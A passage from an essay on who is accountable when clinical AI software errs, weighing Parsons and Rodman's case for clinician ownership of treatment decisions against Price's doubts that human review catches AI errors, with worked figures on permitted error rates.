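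| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software repeatedly overlooked changes of dose in the notes | The manufacturer |
| The hospital gave doctors 30 seconds to check each summary | The hospital |
| The software flagged two conflicting doses and the doctor signed without looking | The doctor |
| The company behind the language model changed it without notice | That company, or a manufacturer that failed to test for changes |

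Several of these can happen at once, and an injured patient cannot easily find out which did. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will reduce this burden. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will be liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent, and their liability to the patient is not reduced if someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. The patient must normally show that the product was defective, but courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

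Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier FDA consultation, hospitals and medical groups said manufacturers should monitor AI devices. A manufacturers' lobby group replied that models that do not change over time may need no monitoring after sale. That argument is unconvincing, because an unchanged model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patient population changes. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening".

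### The argument that a clinician must own the decision

Medical organisations that want developers to be accountable for faulty products still want doctors in charge of care. The AMA urged US senators to prioritise physician oversight, according to *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* in Becker's Hospital Review. The American College of Cardiology told the government that US health care lacks the infrastructure for autonomous AI, according to *Cardiology groups to Trump administration* in Cardiovascular Business. This objection could disappear as hospitals build better systems.

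Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard give a reason for human review that would hold however much the technology improved. A diagnosis does not determine the treatment, so somebody must still decide which risks a particular patient should take, and that depends on the patient's goals and circumstances as well as on medical facts. Their October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News describes in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), accepts that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis.

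Parsons and Rodman argue that guidelines cannot settle the matter because many patients differ from those in the trials on which the guidelines are based. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and somebody has to be accountable for the deviation. A clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

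For example, a blood thinner lowers an elderly patient's risk of stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. The patient may fear disability from a stroke more than death from a bleed, or the reverse. Even if a model predicted both risks perfectly, the patient and doctor would still have to decide whether to use the drug.

The argument has limits. A personal stake can make decisions worse, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary test to avoid a lawsuit. A company that must pay for its system's mistakes also has something to lose, although it has no relationship with the patient to preserve. Some treatment decisions also involve little judgement. A patient who has taken the same drug safely for ten years, with normal blood tests, may not need a doctor to reconsider it at every refill.

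Parsons and Rodman also write that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A doctor who signs 60 summaries in an hour holds a stake but cannot do much reasoning, so by their standard a signature alone does not make anyone accountable in the sense that helps patients.

### The argument against relying on the clinician as a safety check

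Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that clinicians cannot reliably catch AI errors, and a 2026 *BMJ* article makes a similar case. In this view, developers and regulators should test a system as if human review were weak. Otherwise, a promise that a doctor will check the output can excuse a product that is not safe enough.

How accurate the system has to be depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers are assumed to miss. Suppose a regulator wants no more than 0.1% of outputs to reach patients with a consequential error. The permitted rate of consequential errors before review is then 0.1% divided by the share of them that reviewers miss.

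| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest error rate allowed before review |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 60% | 0.25% |
| 15.8% | 0.12% |
| None | 0.1% |

A developer that assumes reviewers will catch 90% of errors can sell a system that makes ten times as many errors as it could if it assumed they would catch none. If the reviewers catch only 15.8%, as the junior clinicians did in the GPT-4o experiment, 0.84% of outputs will reach patients with an error, more than eight times the target.

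Doctors at a children's emergency department removed 82% of the unsupported statements in AI drafts, so a rule that assumed review is worthless would be too strict in some settings and could keep a useful tool from patients. A better rule would let a manufacturer claim only the detection rate it has measured among clinicians like the intended users, with a realistic workload. Without such a measurement, the manufacturer should assume that review adds little. This rule would also give manufacturers a reason to make errors easier to find.

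### Where the two positions are compatible

Parsons and Rodman want clinicians to take responsibility for treatment choices, while Price doubts that clinicians can find a machine's mistakes. Both can be right, because a doctor can be the best person to help a patient decide whether to take apixaban and still be bad at spotting a wrong dose in the fortieth summary of the day.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that people serve several purposes in automated systems, and that lawmakers often add a person without deciding which purpose that person should serve. Two of these purposes, correcting errors and providing someone to hold accountable, require different skills and conditions. To correct errors in discharge summaries, a reviewer needs the ward notes, enough time and a good detection rate. To take responsibility for a treatment, a doctor needs to know the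 patient and have the authority to depart from the AI's advice.

A hospital can therefore keep a doctor responsible for treatment without asking them to reread everything the software produces. The hospital would test the software assuming that the doctor will miss most of its errors, and give the doctor time to discuss the choice with the patient. Neither position requires a doctor to interpret every retinal photograph in a screening programme, since Parsons and Rodman accept that AI will do more diagnosis.

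The positions conflict if a hospital treats accountability as proof of safety. Making a doctor answerable for an error does not make the error easier to see, and the threat of punishment may lead the doctor to reject sound advice as well as bad. Parsons and Rodman's argument also has a possible drawback that better testing would not remove. If an AI's treatment choices led to better outcomes than the choices of doctors who overruled it, even after taking patients' goals into account, keeping the final decision with doctors would harm some patients. Whether to accept that harm is partly for patients to decide, and some might prefer the AI's choice.
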